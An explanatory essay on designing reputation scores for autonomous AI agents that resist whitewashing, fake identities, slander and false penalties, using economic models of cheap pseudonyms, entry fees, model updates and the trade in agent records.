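# Designing reputation scores for autonomous AI agents that resist whitewashing and false penalties

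## What a reputation score for an AI agent does and how it can fail

A reputation score is a number that summarizes reports of a trader's past conduct to help strangers decide whether to deal with that trader. Buyers on eBay have relied on such scores for decades. AI agents now need them too. These are software systems built on AI models that take actions, such as buying or delivering a service, with little human supervision. Agents pay each other and ordinary web services for data, searches and computing, usually without a contract and often with no information about who is behind the other party.

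Suppose a bank's agent has to check 200 small suppliers and needs the figures from each one's annual accounts in a table. Two services will extract them for 3 cents a document, and the agent has used neither before. That price is typical of agent payments. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) cites figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis showing that 87% of agent payments on Base, a network run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents. The whole job costs $6, too little to justify phoning a previous customer, so the agent has to choose using the reports in a public registry. The older service has 350 reports, 340 of them favourable, while the newer one appeared nine days ago and has 12, all favourable.

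### Hidden quality and hidden action

The purchase could go wrong because the service is bad at the work. It might misread scanned tables, and the bank would find out only weeks later, if ever. Economists call this hidden quality, or adverse selection. A capable service could also cheat. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and keeps its earnings, might take the $6 and send back 200 rows of invented figures, because inventing them costs less than extracting them. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard.

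A reputation score helps users tell good agents from bad ones when they can't see an agent's quality in advance. It also discourages cheating that users can't directly observe, because an operator who cheats now will lose business later. ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a security analysis from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists both among the goals of a reputation system and adds that the punishment generally has to exceed the possible gain from cheating.

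A design can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. The simplest score is the share of favourable reports over an agent's whole life. If an agent's quality never changes and the reports are honest, this score is a good estimate, and every new report improves it. But each new report also weakens it as a deterrent. If the older service, which stands at 97.1%, cheats its next 20 customers and all 20 complain, its score falls to 91.9%. A service with ten times the history and the same average would fall only to 96.6%. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) notes that where a score gives old and recent conduct equal weight, a cheat with a long good history can misbehave for a while at little risk.

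It is just as easy to build a registry with the opposite flaw, one that deters cheating but doesn't help clients choose between agents. If a registry removes any agent after one proven failure to deliver, few operators will risk cheating. But every agent still listed will have the same spotless record, so the bank's agent can't tell which of them can read a scanned table. Hoffman and colleagues judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings. That is a fair test of how well a system sorts agents, but it undervalues deterrence, because an effective threat leaves little misconduct to predict.

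### Agents, operators, models and raters

The older service's 350 reports are about an agent, but the operator collects the money, so a penalty deters only if it reaches the operator. The quality of the work depends heavily on the underlying model, which the operator often rents from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and which thousands of unrelated agents may also use. The reports come from raters, the people or agents who describe a dealing they had or claim to have had. Raters also have their own interests, and one rater may be the competitor who registered nine days ago.

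A person who sells cameras on eBay both owns the account and does the work, and stays roughly the same person from month to month. An AI agent's operator can replace its underlying model in seconds and keep the name and the 350 reports, which then describe a system that no longer exists. The operator can just as easily keep the system and change its name, or run fifty copies under different names. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that agents may forge identities, replace their code or move between domains to evade responsibility. They note that older algorithms such as EigenTrust, which computes trust in file-sharing networks from participants' experience of one another, assume fairly stable identities.

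This problem is worse for agents because they work faster. A camera seller who turns dishonest can defraud perhaps a few dozen buyers before complaints appear. An agent that answers ten requests a second can answer 6,000 in ten minutes, all under the score it had at the start.

Agents can also write ratings, after every call and at almost no cost. Honest ones could supply a score with far more evidence than eBay's buyers ever did, and a dishonest operator could use the same ability to flood it. So far this is mostly a prospect. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on Ethereum's research forum, found that ordinary wallet accounts left most of the feedback in the registries of ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agents' identities and reputations, and that interactions between agents were rare. (An ordinary wallet may of course have a program behind it.)

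### How agents pay, and where the reports go

The bank's agent needs a way to communicate with the two services. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find and message each other, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Neither protocol determines whether the other party is trustworthy.

For payment, many agents use x402, a protocol with which software pays for online services inside ordinary web requests. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's HTTP standard set aside in 1997 and that lay idle until Coinbase revived it in 2025. A foundation under the Linux Foundation, with Visa, Mastercard and Google among its 40 members, now oversees the protocol. Coinbase's *How it works* sets out the exchange:

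1. The agent requests a document, and the server replies with a price, a payee and the forms of payment it accepts.
2. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again with the payment attached.
3. The server asks a facilitator, an intermediary that checks and executes payments, to verify it.
4. The server does the work, asks the facilitator to settle the payment, and then returns the result.

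The buyer pays before seeing the goods. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) point out in *Agentic Settlement Protocol* that nobody can reverse x402's basic "exact" payment once it has gone through, and that the protocol's standard payment schemes have no hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. They are proposing their own settlement layer, so they have a reason to stress this gap, but they acknowledge that extensions to x402 already add escrow and refunds. Escrow makes sense for a hotel room but not for a 3-cent extraction, where a bad report is almost the only sanction a buyer has.

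ERC-8004 provides a place to record that report. The standard went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026 and has since spread to others. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three public registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token linked to a file that lists what the agent does and where to reach it. The token is transferable, so an operator can sell an identity along with its record.

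The Reputation Registry lets anyone with a blockchain address rate any agent, except the agent's owner and the addresses the owner has authorised to manage it. An owner can get around this restriction by opening another wallet. For each report, the registry stores a number, the position of its decimal point, two free-text tags that name what the number measures (such as uptime or success rate), and a flag that shows whether the rater has withdrawn the report. Withdrawn reports are not deleted, and anyone can reply to a report. The transaction log can also link to a more detailed file stored elsewhere, which may include proof of payment. Because this proof is optional, people can rate an agent without having bought anything, which is one reason Xiong and colleagues conclude that the registry, as deployed, cannot function as a trust signal.

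Earlier versions were stricter about who could leave feedback. The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), had the rated agent authorise each client's feedback when it accepted the task. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept the authorisation but stated that it only partly prevented spam. The deployed version appears to have dropped it, since a code example from Quicknode, a blockchain infrastructure company, shows a client submitting a score of 85 for "quality" with no signature from the rated agent. There is a case for either rule, because an agent that can refuse authorisation can block feedback from customers it means to cheat, while an open registry accepts complaints from people who have never dealt with the agent.

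The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by a validator who reruns the job and stakes money on the answer. It would help most with hidden quality, where a customer's opinion is weakest as evidence. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three networks they studied up to mid-May 2026.

### The main attacks

Hoffman and colleagues and ENISA classify the ways to corrupt a score somewhat differently, but the core of both lists is the same.

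- Whitewashing: an operator abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one.
- Sybil identities: one party controls many identities that pose as independent participants, and uses them to write ratings or to keep spare names in reserve.
- Self-promotion: an operator arranges false favourable reports about its own agent. ENISA's term is ballot stuffing.
- Slander, or badmouthing: raters file deliberately false negative reports, to ruin a competitor or to extort money for clearing its name.
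- Building a record and then cheating: an agent behaves well until its score is high, then spends the score on fraud. Hoffman and colleagues call such participants traitors.

Both works treat that last attack as a form of whitewashing, since the cheater often changes names afterwards. The two should be kept separate because they need different defences. A fee for new identities makes it more expensive to escape a bad record, but does not by itself stop anyone from exploiting a good one.

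Agent payments suit the traitor because an operator could earn a good record on thousands of tiny sales before cheating on a big one. FintecDaily counts more than $50 million in x402 payments across about 165 million transactions. About 120 million of those were payments of 10 cents or less on Base, which together cannot exceed $12 million, so most of the money moves in a minority of larger payments. ENISA describes the same attack in online markets and suggests giving more weight to reports on larger deals, but notes that sellers then have less reason to be honest in small ones.

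Attackers can combine these methods. Colluding identities can buy from one another and leave positive reports, so even proof of payment does not rule out self-promotion. They can slander anyone who complains about them, so that a system that weights raters by their own reputation discounts the complaint. Hoffman and colleagues also describe colluders who split into two teams. One team behaves honestly and keeps the other's scores up while the other cheats, and then they swap roles.

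The bank's agent therefore can't tell from these reports alone which service to trust. A good new service could earn twelve perfect reports in nine days, but so could a struck-off cheat that returned under a new name and bought a dozen documents from itself. The ten complaints against the older service may record real failures, or the newcomer may have filed them to discredit a competitor.

### Why harsher penalties do not settle it

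Punishing cheats harder and for longer can also hurt honest agents. According to Hoffman and colleagues, a score that reacts strongly to negative reports catches misconduct quickly but makes honest agents easier to slander, while one that reacts weakly resists slander but lets cheats carry on. An honest agent can also look unreliable because of a temporary network fault. Any loss of score that an agent's conduct did not warrant, whether through error or slander, is a false penalty.

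The chance to start again changes the sums further. Let *g* be what an operator gains by cheating, *p* the chance that the cheating lowers the score, and *L* the future earnings that a lower score destroys. With a fixed identity, cheating does not pay as long as *pL* is greater than *g*. But suppose the operator can return under a new name at a cost *c*, which covers registration and the business lost while the new identity proves itself. A cheat who gets caught will choose the cheaper way out, so the condition for deterrence becomes

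*p* × min(*L*, *c*) > *g*.

If cheating brings in $40, half of all cheating shows up in the score, and starting again costs $30, the expected loss is $15, so cheating is profitable. Raising the penalty *L* from $500 to $5,000 doesn't change this, because a cheat who is caught starts again and never bears the penalty. An honest agent that loses its score through an error, but keeps its name because regular customers know it, bears the full penalty. Once *L* exceeds *c*, the cost of starting again, a harsher penalty hurts only those who stay, and it gives wrongly penalised operators the same reason to leave as guilty ones.

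A system can also raise *c* by charging for registration or by lowering the newcomer score, which is the score an identity with no history receives, along with the access that score gives. According to ENISA, cheats will change identity regularly if newcomers are trusted until they misbehave, but if newcomers start with no trust, honest ones are punished for offences they did not commit and may give up.

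## Whitewashing: what it costs to start again under a new name

Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed a formal version of ENISA's dilemma over newcomers in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They proved that as long as new names are free, a market has to treat some honest newcomers badly, and they calculated how badly. They had eBay sellers and online support groups in mind. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) extends the concern to AI agents, whose operators can use software to create and coordinate the new names.

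### A market where names are free

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large number of players meet in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both defect, neither earns anything. After each round, a fraction *α* of the players leave for good and the same number arrive. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but nobody can see who is behind it, so a player with a new name looks exactly like a new arrival. Every player is capable of doing the work, so the only risk is hidden action, meaning that a player may choose to defect.

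If players can't change names, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Each player cooperates with everyone, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the last round. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 now and lowers it by 2 in the next round, if the player is still there. Players therefore gain nothing on average by defecting as long as no more than half of them leave each round, so everyone cooperates and gets a payoff of 1 per round.

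Punishing individual defectors doesn't work when players can change names freely. A player can defect, take a new name, be welcomed as a newcomer, and defect again. Players could threaten to stop all cooperation forever after a single defection, which would deter defectors because nobody wants to bring the whole market down, but only if nobody defected by accident. In practice, people hit the wrong key and connections drop. In Friedman and Resnick's model, once each player has a small chance of defecting by accident, one slip ends all trade. Shorter collective punishments fail too, because in a large market somebody slips in almost every round.

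A custom that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" does survive. Newcomers cooperate, but established players sometimes defect against them anyway. In milder versions on eBay, sellers waited for a new buyer's check to clear before mailing the goods, and new sellers had to accept lower prices.

The dues have to be just large enough to spoil the plan of cheating and coming back. Take a very large market and ignore mistakes. An established player who defects gains 1. With probability 1 − *α* it is still around for the next round, now as a newcomer. If it then meets an established player who collects dues, it gets −1 where it would have had 1, a loss of 2. If it meets another newcomer, it loses 1, because it could have been collecting dues itself. The average loss is 2 − *α*, so established players must collect in at least this share of rounds:

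1 / [(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)].

If a tenth of the players leave each round, that comes to 58%. With each collection, the newcomer loses 2 and the other player gains 1, so the market loses 1. The average payoff drops from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.947.

### Why no cleverer custom avoids the loss

Friedman and Resnick prove that, whatever the market's customs, a player with a good record must expect to do sufficiently better on average than a newcomer, or somebody will cheat and re-enter under a new name. They also prove that the most efficient way to create this gap is to let established players defect against newcomers, because each defection raises the established player's payoff and lowers the newcomer's.

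Charging dues only after a round in which someone defected would rarely spare newcomers. With a thousand players who each defect by mistake 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 passes without a defection. Adjusting the dues to the number of defections doesn't help much either, because in a large market one player's defection barely changes the total, and so barely affects how that player is treated when it returns under a new name.

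The theorem requires that fewer than 30% of players leave each round and that the market is large enough to produce many mistakes. It also assumes an accurate public history, which no agent registry has. If half of all cheating goes unrecorded, the gap between old and new names must be twice as wide.

### Entry fees, and names issued once

A market can replace the dues with a fee for each new name. If it shares the fees among existing players, nothing is lost overall, but players have a reason to stay and collect a share, and those who expect to leave soon never earn their fee back. If the market keeps the money or gives it away, the fee may shut out people who can't afford it.

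Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a tenth of the players leave each round and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. A rich player who cheats has a 90% chance of staying and needing a new name, so the fee for a name must be at least 111 to cancel out a gain of 1 from cheating. A poor player won't pay more than 10, because that is the most it can expect to earn before it leaves. The best available fee will often exclude some honest players and still fail to stop the richest cheats. An agent market could easily have a similar gap in wealth between hobbyists and well-funded fraudsters.

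Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where an intermediary gives each person at most one special name per market. Ordinary names remain available, but everyone defects against them, so nobody wants one. A newcomer with a special name can't come back with a second, so others can trust it from the start. Cooperation is then nearly complete, for rich and poor players alike.

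The intermediary does not need to learn which name belongs to which person. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an analogy. The applicant puts the chosen name and a sheet of carbon paper in an envelope, seals it, and signs the outside with their real signature. The intermediary checks that this person has never applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the name inside.

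They also list weaknesses. An intermediary can guess who is who if applicants use their names right away. Cheats can borrow other people's real identities. Competing issuers would have to share their lists of past applicants, so one issuer ends up with a monopoly. And someone has to decide which activities a single name covers. Covering more of them makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also links activities that people may want to keep apart.

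Friedman and Resnick's scheme starts from people, each with one true identity. It is harder to apply to agents because one operator may have good reasons to run fifty of them, so the single name would have to belong to the operator.

### When it is cheap to penalise newcomers

The dues reduce earnings by about half the value of one good trade per player, however long that player stays. This is half a percent of earnings over a stay of a hundred rounds and 11% over a stay of five.

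Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) reached a similar conclusion in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, which models file-sharing networks where users are tempted to download without sharing. Each user has a fixed level of generosity and contributes if it outweighs the current burden of contributing. That burden grows as the share of contributors falls, so the network can collapse if users are not generous enough. Giving free-riders worse service helps, but they can escape the penalty by rejoining under new names. The network can respond by giving all newcomers worse service, which Feldman and colleagues found seriously harms performance only when turnover is high.

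Turnover among agents could be very high. A document-extraction service may run for years, but an operator can also start an agent for one job and delete it an hour later. In a market full of short-lived agents, nearly every agent is a newcomer, so a penalty on all newcomers would apply to most honest transactions.

A system could be more selective by treating strangers according to how earlier strangers behaved, so that honest newcomers face a smaller penalty when there are few cheats. Feldman and Chuang describe this policy in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* and credit it to Feldman, Lai and colleagues, in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. It seems worth trying, but an established agent could register fifty newcomers and have them all misbehave, which would make the system shut out real competitors. A low rate of cheating could also be misleading.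 If few newcomers cheat because the system is strict with them, relaxing it will bring the cheats back.

### How long a newcomer has to wait

Suppose an honest agent earns 1 per period, and cheating brings in a one-time extra 5. A cheating agent always gets caught, and its operator then registers a new identity, which earns nothing for *k* periods. Each period of delay multiplies the value of income by 0.95, because the operator prefers money sooner and might not be in business later.

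Cheating today costs the operator the income of the next *k* periods:

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95*ᵏ* = 19 × (1 − 0.95*ᵏ*).

At *k* = 5 this is 4.30, so cheating for 5 still pays. At *k* = 6 it is 5.03, and cheating stops paying.

Every honest newcomer waits the same six periods. An honest agent would be worth 20 to its operator if it could start work at once, but the wait reduces that by 5.30, more than a quarter. This loss is slightly more than a cheat could have stolen, because the entry cost has to match what an established agent could gain by cheating, whatever the newcomer intends or could get away with.

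Small changes in the assumptions make the wait much longer. If only half of all cheating gets caught, *k* rises from 6 to 15. If the discount factor is 0.8, as it might be for an agent that its operator expects to replace after about five periods, no wait is long enough, because the operator would lose only 4 even if it lost all future income. Waiting periods then burden honest entrants without deterring cheats.

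### A new name must be worth less than a damaged one

So far the cheat always abandons its old name. Whether it really does so depends on what that name is still worth. Let *A* be the value of a clean record from the next period on, *D* the value of a damaged record, and *N* the value of a new identity after all entry costs. An operator that stays after a penalty loses *A* − *D*. One that leaves loses *A* − *N*. An operator therefore keeps its old name only if

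*N* ≤ *D*.

In the example, *A* is 20, and the six-period wait makes *N* equal to 14.70. If the registry suspends an agent for six periods for cheating, *D* is also 14.70, and the operator gains nothing by leaving. A ten-period suspension lowers *D* to 11.97, which is below *N*, so the operator re-registers and is back at work after six periods. To prevent this, the registry would have to make every newcomer wait at least ten periods too.

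Cheating is deterred if a cheat loses more by starting again than it gained by cheating, which doesn't require *N* ≤ *D*. Under Friedman and Resnick's dues-paying custom, players with a spoiled name are even supposed to take a new one. Feldman and Chuang's *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* shows the difference between the two conditions in a similar game. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. If the game continues each round with probability 0.95, their formula implies that honest players do better than name-changing cheats once a new name costs more than about 2.1. But a cheat still prefers buying new names to keeping its old one until the price reaches 4.

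The stricter condition matters because records warn clients as well as deter misconduct. When a service that misreads scanned tables changes its name, its next clients lose that warning. Honest operators also change names if a false penalty pushes their score below a newcomer's. Defences against manipulation can add to such errors. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, used synthetic data to test a rule that scores each account by the lowest of several measures. Networks of fake identities lost rank unless the attack was small, but honest accounts' ranks also matched their quality less closely. A lower newcomer score would give misjudged operators less reason to start again, but it would also disadvantage honest newcomers.

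The extreme version is to start every newcomer with the lowest possible score, as in Sporas, an older reputation system that Prost cites. Nobody can then improve their position by changing names, but an honest newcomer has the same score as the worst cheat. Unlike a waiting period, which ends by itself, a low score improves only when somebody hires the agent, and a bank's agent that picks the highest score will never hire it.

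Feldman and Chuang studied how much a population can safely trust strangers. In their second model, honest players help anyone with a good record and help strangers some of the time, while whitewashers never help and always appear as strangers. The honest players can win only if they help strangers less than half the time, and even that may not be enough. This caution also leads honest players to refuse one another. The one-half limit shouldn't be applied to a real registry, because it comes from the model's assumption that half of the honest players start with a good record. The conflict between keeping whitewashers out and letting honest strangers in doesn't depend on that assumption.

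### Charging for entry when software does the registering

Many websites discourage people from opening extra accounts by making registration slightly tedious, which works because people's time is limited. Traupman (2007) mentions CAPTCHAs and small computing tasks as ways to stop programs from opening hundreds of accounts. A CAPTCHA makes little sense in an agent registry, where the honest applicants are programs too. Computing tasks do make each new account more expensive, but they waste electricity and are least effective at deterring attackers with cheap hardware.

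A worse problem with waiting periods, which the worked example leaves out, is that an operator can serve them in advance. It can register twenty identities in January and leave them idle. If it cheats in July, a replacement has already served its six waiting periods, so starting again costs almost nothing. Waiting deters whitewashing only if the operator has to commit something scarce to each identity in the meantime, such as money or real work.

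A fee does apply to every spare name. In the example, a fee of 5.27 would deter a cheat about as well as the six-period wait, at about the same cost to an honest entrant, and somebody gets to use the money. But fees work badly when payments are tiny. The older extraction service charges 3 cents a document. If it answers ten requests a second with invented figures, it can take $180 in ten minutes. If half of such frauds go unrecorded, the cost of starting again has to exceed $360, and an honest newcomer would need to sell 12,000 extractions to take in that much. Traupman doubted that fees high enough to prevent abuse could be low enough not to discourage honest users, and 3-cent sales make such a fee even harder to set.

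If the registry limits how much any agent can sell before the first reports arrive, a cheat can take less, so a much smaller fee is enough. Prost points out that such limits work only if identities cost something, since an operator could otherwise spread the same fraud over a hundred names.

A refundable deposit is easier on honest entrants than a plain fee because they only lose the use of the money temporarily. But someone has to decide who forfeits a deposit, and a wrong decision takes an honest operator's money as well as its score. Plain fees require no such decision, which Friedman and Resnick saw as their advantage.

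Small first jobs limit the damage a new identity can do and need no money up front. But in Friedman and Resnick's analysis, they waste trade that both sides would have wanted, whereas with a discount the customer gains what the newcomer loses. For software that costs little to run, a month at half price may be a better start than a month of tiny orders. Either way, the customers have to be independent of the operator, or the operator will buy from itself.

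Finally, an existing member can vouch for the newcomer and share the loss if it cheats. Prost includes this, along with a probation period, in MagMell, a design for scientific publishing that nobody has built yet. A sponsor needs a good record, which is harder for an operator to mass-produce than a new name. There still needs to be a limit on how many newcomers each member can vouch for. Suppose a record is worth 20, a sponsor forfeits 6 each time a newcomer it vouched for cheats, and each cheat brings in 5. An operator that vouches for ten of its own agents can steal 50 and lose at most the 20 its record is worth. With a limit of three, it steals 15 and loses 18.

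Vouching is hard on newcomers who know nobody, and some sponsors will start selling their support. Selling support may not be a bad thing, because a sponsor who stands to lose 6 has a reason to test the newcomer's work before accepting its money, while a registry that charges everyone a flat fee does not.

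## What the score is attached to: agent, version or operator

Fees, deposits and sponsorship penalise an identity, so they work only if that identity includes whatever caused the misconduct. The older extraction service's registry entry represents a software version, a rented model, a running program with a memory of past jobs, and an operator. A registry could attach its record to any of these, but each choice leaves different causes of misconduct unscored.

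### What each choice leaves out

ERC-8004 attaches feedback to the agent's registry entry. This is simple, because the entry's number never changes and whoever holds its key can prove control of it. But the standard lets the owner replace the file that describes the agent, including the address where clients reach it, and keep all the feedback. A developer on the Ethereum forum objected that the entry does not identify the underlying model, although an agent can behave very differently with a different model.

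A registry could instead score each software version, identified by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. Each report would then describe one exact program, but each program would get few reports. If the newer service's operator revises the prompt every week, each version will get about nine reports. Agents that learn on the job change even faster. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, points out that a fingerprint of a model's weights is out of date after the first update in the field. Publishing a fingerprint also doesn't prove that the program behind it did the work.

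Scoring the underlying model would produce plenty of evidence, since thousands of agents may use the same one. The score would help the bank's agent guess whether an unknown service can read a scanned table. It would be almost useless against fraud, because an operator can invent figures with any model. One operator's fraud would also lower the score of thousands of unrelated agents.

Users tend to think of an agent as the thing that remembers them. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines it similarly, as an installed identity, a memory, and a body of code that includes prompts and tools. The model and the server are replaceable. Zhao and Zhao moved one agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude with its memory and task history intact, and they count it as the same agent. This definition is useful for deciding which program may continue unfinished work,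 but less useful for deciding whether old reports about the agent still apply. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their tests do not show that an agent behaves the same after such a move.

A registry can't determine whether an agent has been replaced by questioning it. Zhao and Zhao's *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) installed fictional identities in agents and asked about them in different ways. The agents named the identity they descended from in all 48 direct answers, but in only one of 48 free self-descriptions. Qin and colleagues could not tell two leading models apart by testing whether agents followed an operator's rules. Such questioning would raise suspicion about agents that hadn't changed and miss some replacements.

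The remaining option is to score the operator, who gains from cheating and can't shed a record by changing software. But one operator's agents may differ greatly in quality, and the operator is hard to identify. Xiong and colleagues found that 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents registered on Ethereum. Some large holders are platforms that register agents for other people. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 on to different addresses. Scoring by the original wallet would give thousands of unrelated people a shared score, and would treat an operator with fifty wallets as fifty operators.

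Reports contain information about both hidden quality and hidden action. Quality depends mostly on the agent's current software and model, while honesty in how it acts depends mostly on the operator. A registry can use the same reports to keep a separate record of each, but the two records need different treatment when the software, model or operator changes.

### Updates

Restarting an agent or moving it to another server should not change the operator's record or the agent's quality record. When the model changes or the prompt changes substantially, the operator's record should carry over in full, but the quality record should shrink. *Tempting the Agent* treats a score and the depth of the record behind it as separate quantities, and an update is a reason to keep the score and reduce the depth.

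Suppose the older service switches to a cheaper model that fails on its next 20 documents. If the old reports count at full weight, they again keep its score at 91.9%. If the registry counts each old report as a tenth of a report, the service still starts at 97.1%, but that score is now based on the equivalent of 34 favourable reports out of 35, so 20 complaints lower it to 61.8%.

If an update reduces the weight of an agent's earlier reports, an operator could announce trivial updates to dilute a bad record. For example, suppose an agent has 60 favourable reports out of 100, and its operator buys 20 jobs from it and praises them all. The score rises to 66.7% if the old reports keep their full weight, but to 86.7% if an update has just cut their weight to a tenth. The registry can remove this advantage by calculating the score with and without the reduction and publishing the lower result.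 However, an operator who really has fixed a bad agent then gets no quick credit for it.

Operators with good records have the opposite temptation, to keep quiet about a change. Zhang and colleagues propose an identity that binds together the responsible user, the agent's code and a reference for later checks, with a chain of updates that the operator signs. Qin and colleagues built a system that lets a robot learn freely within limits fixed in advance but requires the operator's signature for a new model supplier. The limits concern what the robot is permitted to do, so its work could get worse without anyone having to sign.

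Sometimes the operator doesn't know that the model has changed either, because the company that hosts it can replace it under the same name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore gives part of the job to model developers, who should signal material changes so that agents have to prove their identity and properties again. Without that signal, the people running a registry will mostly learn of an unannounced change from bad results.

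### Copies and mergers

Zhao and Zhao note that when someone copies an agent's files to a second server, both copies have the same identifier. They propose letting only one copy at a time act with the agent's authority. This helps an honest operator avoid confusion, but they acknowledge that it can't stop a malicious copy that has its own working credentials.

A reputation registry can allow copies of an agent, since a service may run fifty of them to handle demand. Copies that share a name and a configuration should share one record, so that a complaint about any copy counts against all of them. Any limit on what the agent may sell has to apply to the copies combined. Otherwise an operator could turn one good record into fifty and use each to cheat a different set of clients.

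A copy under a new name is a harder case. It runs the same software, so some of the original's quality record is relevant, but it should count as less evidence. If complaints about the copy don't reach the original's operator, though, the operator can use copies for fraud and keep the original's record clean. So the operator's record should cover both, unless the copy really belongs to someone else.

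Merging two agents can hide the weaker one's record. If an agent with 380 favourable reports out of 400 absorbs one with 14 out of 20, the pooled score is 93.8%, which barely reflects the weaker agent's 70%. It would be safer to start the merged agent at the lower of the two scores and give that score little weight, so that new reports can correct it quickly. An operator who thinks this unfair can retire the weaker agent instead, but its failures stay on the operator's record.

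### Buying and selling records

When an ERC-8004 identity is transferred to a new owner, the registry clears the address that receives the agent's payments but keeps the reports about the agent. In *What Does It Mean to Sell an AI Agent?*, Antoine (2026) imagines a competitor offering $50,000 for an agent with 2,400 completed jobs. The competitor might be paying partly for the software and partly for the agent's record.

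*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models this trade in company names. Each firm's only asset is a name that summarises its past, and customers can't see when the name changes owner. Names are always traded in this market, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Bad owners have a strong interest in buying them because, unlike good owners, they can't build a good record through their own work.

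Hidden sales make every agent's record less informative, even if that agent was never sold. Suppose a tenth of the agents with a 97% success rate have been sold. Half of the new owners maintain the quality, and the rest deliver proper work only 50% of the time. A client who can't tell which agents were sold has to expect a 94.7% success rate from each of them. If the sales are visible, the client can expect 97% from the unsold agents and 73.5% from the sold ones.

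Keeping sales hidden may help deter cheating. An operator about to leave the market has no future customers to lose, so it may as well cheat unless it can sell its name. In Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* concludes that owners therefore keep making an effort to the end, and that the market for names can collapse if changes of ownership become public. Other models give less reason for secrecy. Filipovich (2000) found that, in several economies with poorly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse. Hakenes and Peitz, in *Observable Reputation Trading*, found that a reputation can keep its value even when customers see the sale, because good new owners buy from good old ones and retain their best customers.

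The customers in that last model learn an owner's quality through experience and can stay with a firm they like. A bank's agent making one $6 purchase has no such experience, so disclosing a sale might reduce the price of an agent's record considerably. Disclosure still looks like the better rule for agents, because a secret market lets a cheat return by buying a clean record. If one sells for $200, starting again never costs more than that, however long newcomers have to wait. After a sale, the quality record could carry over at reduced depth if the software and model came with it, but the honesty record should be the buyer's own.

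Current proposals for Ethereum agents disagree about how to handle the sale of an agent. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) securely transfers the agent's private data to the new owner, and according to Antoine the agent's reputation transfers too. *ERC-8170* lets agents produce copies with recorded lineage. Antoine explains that the buyer gets a copy with no reputation of its own, and that the proposal doesn't specify whether the copy's misconduct affects its parent. A third design prevents sales by locking the agent's token in the agent's own account, but permission to run the agent can still pass to someone else.

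Control can also change without a visible transfer. *ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026), a draft, would let an agent's identity follow another token, such as a collectible character. Whoever bought the character would control the agent, while the ownership record in ERC-8004 stayed the same. The link between the agent and the character is public, but a client has to know to look for it. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* instead makes identities non-transferable. That stops open sales, but an operator can still hand over a key in private or sell the company that holds it. A ban could therefore replace open sales with hidden ones, the situation in Tadelis's model.

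### Holding an operator responsible

If a registry verifies the person or firm behind each agent, an operator removed for cheating can't return just by opening another wallet, and clients can see which agents have the same operator. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, service address, model or software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past evidence. The Singapore Consensus recommends credentials that expire and that the agent can't transfer.

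Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the link from an agent's actions to a human "thin" identity and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers. They think law also needs "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals, because owners can't fully control what their agents do. They propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, that humans own and AIs run. It would act only through a digital certificate and would own the money and computing power its agents need. They predict that the AIs in charge would therefore have a reason to give authority only to AIs that share their goals, and that each company would come to behave like a single agent over time. A-corps do not exist yet, though CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) reports that Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for AI-run companies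 in May. If a reputation score were attached to an A-corp, it would matter whether the record followed the human owners when they closed that company and opened another.

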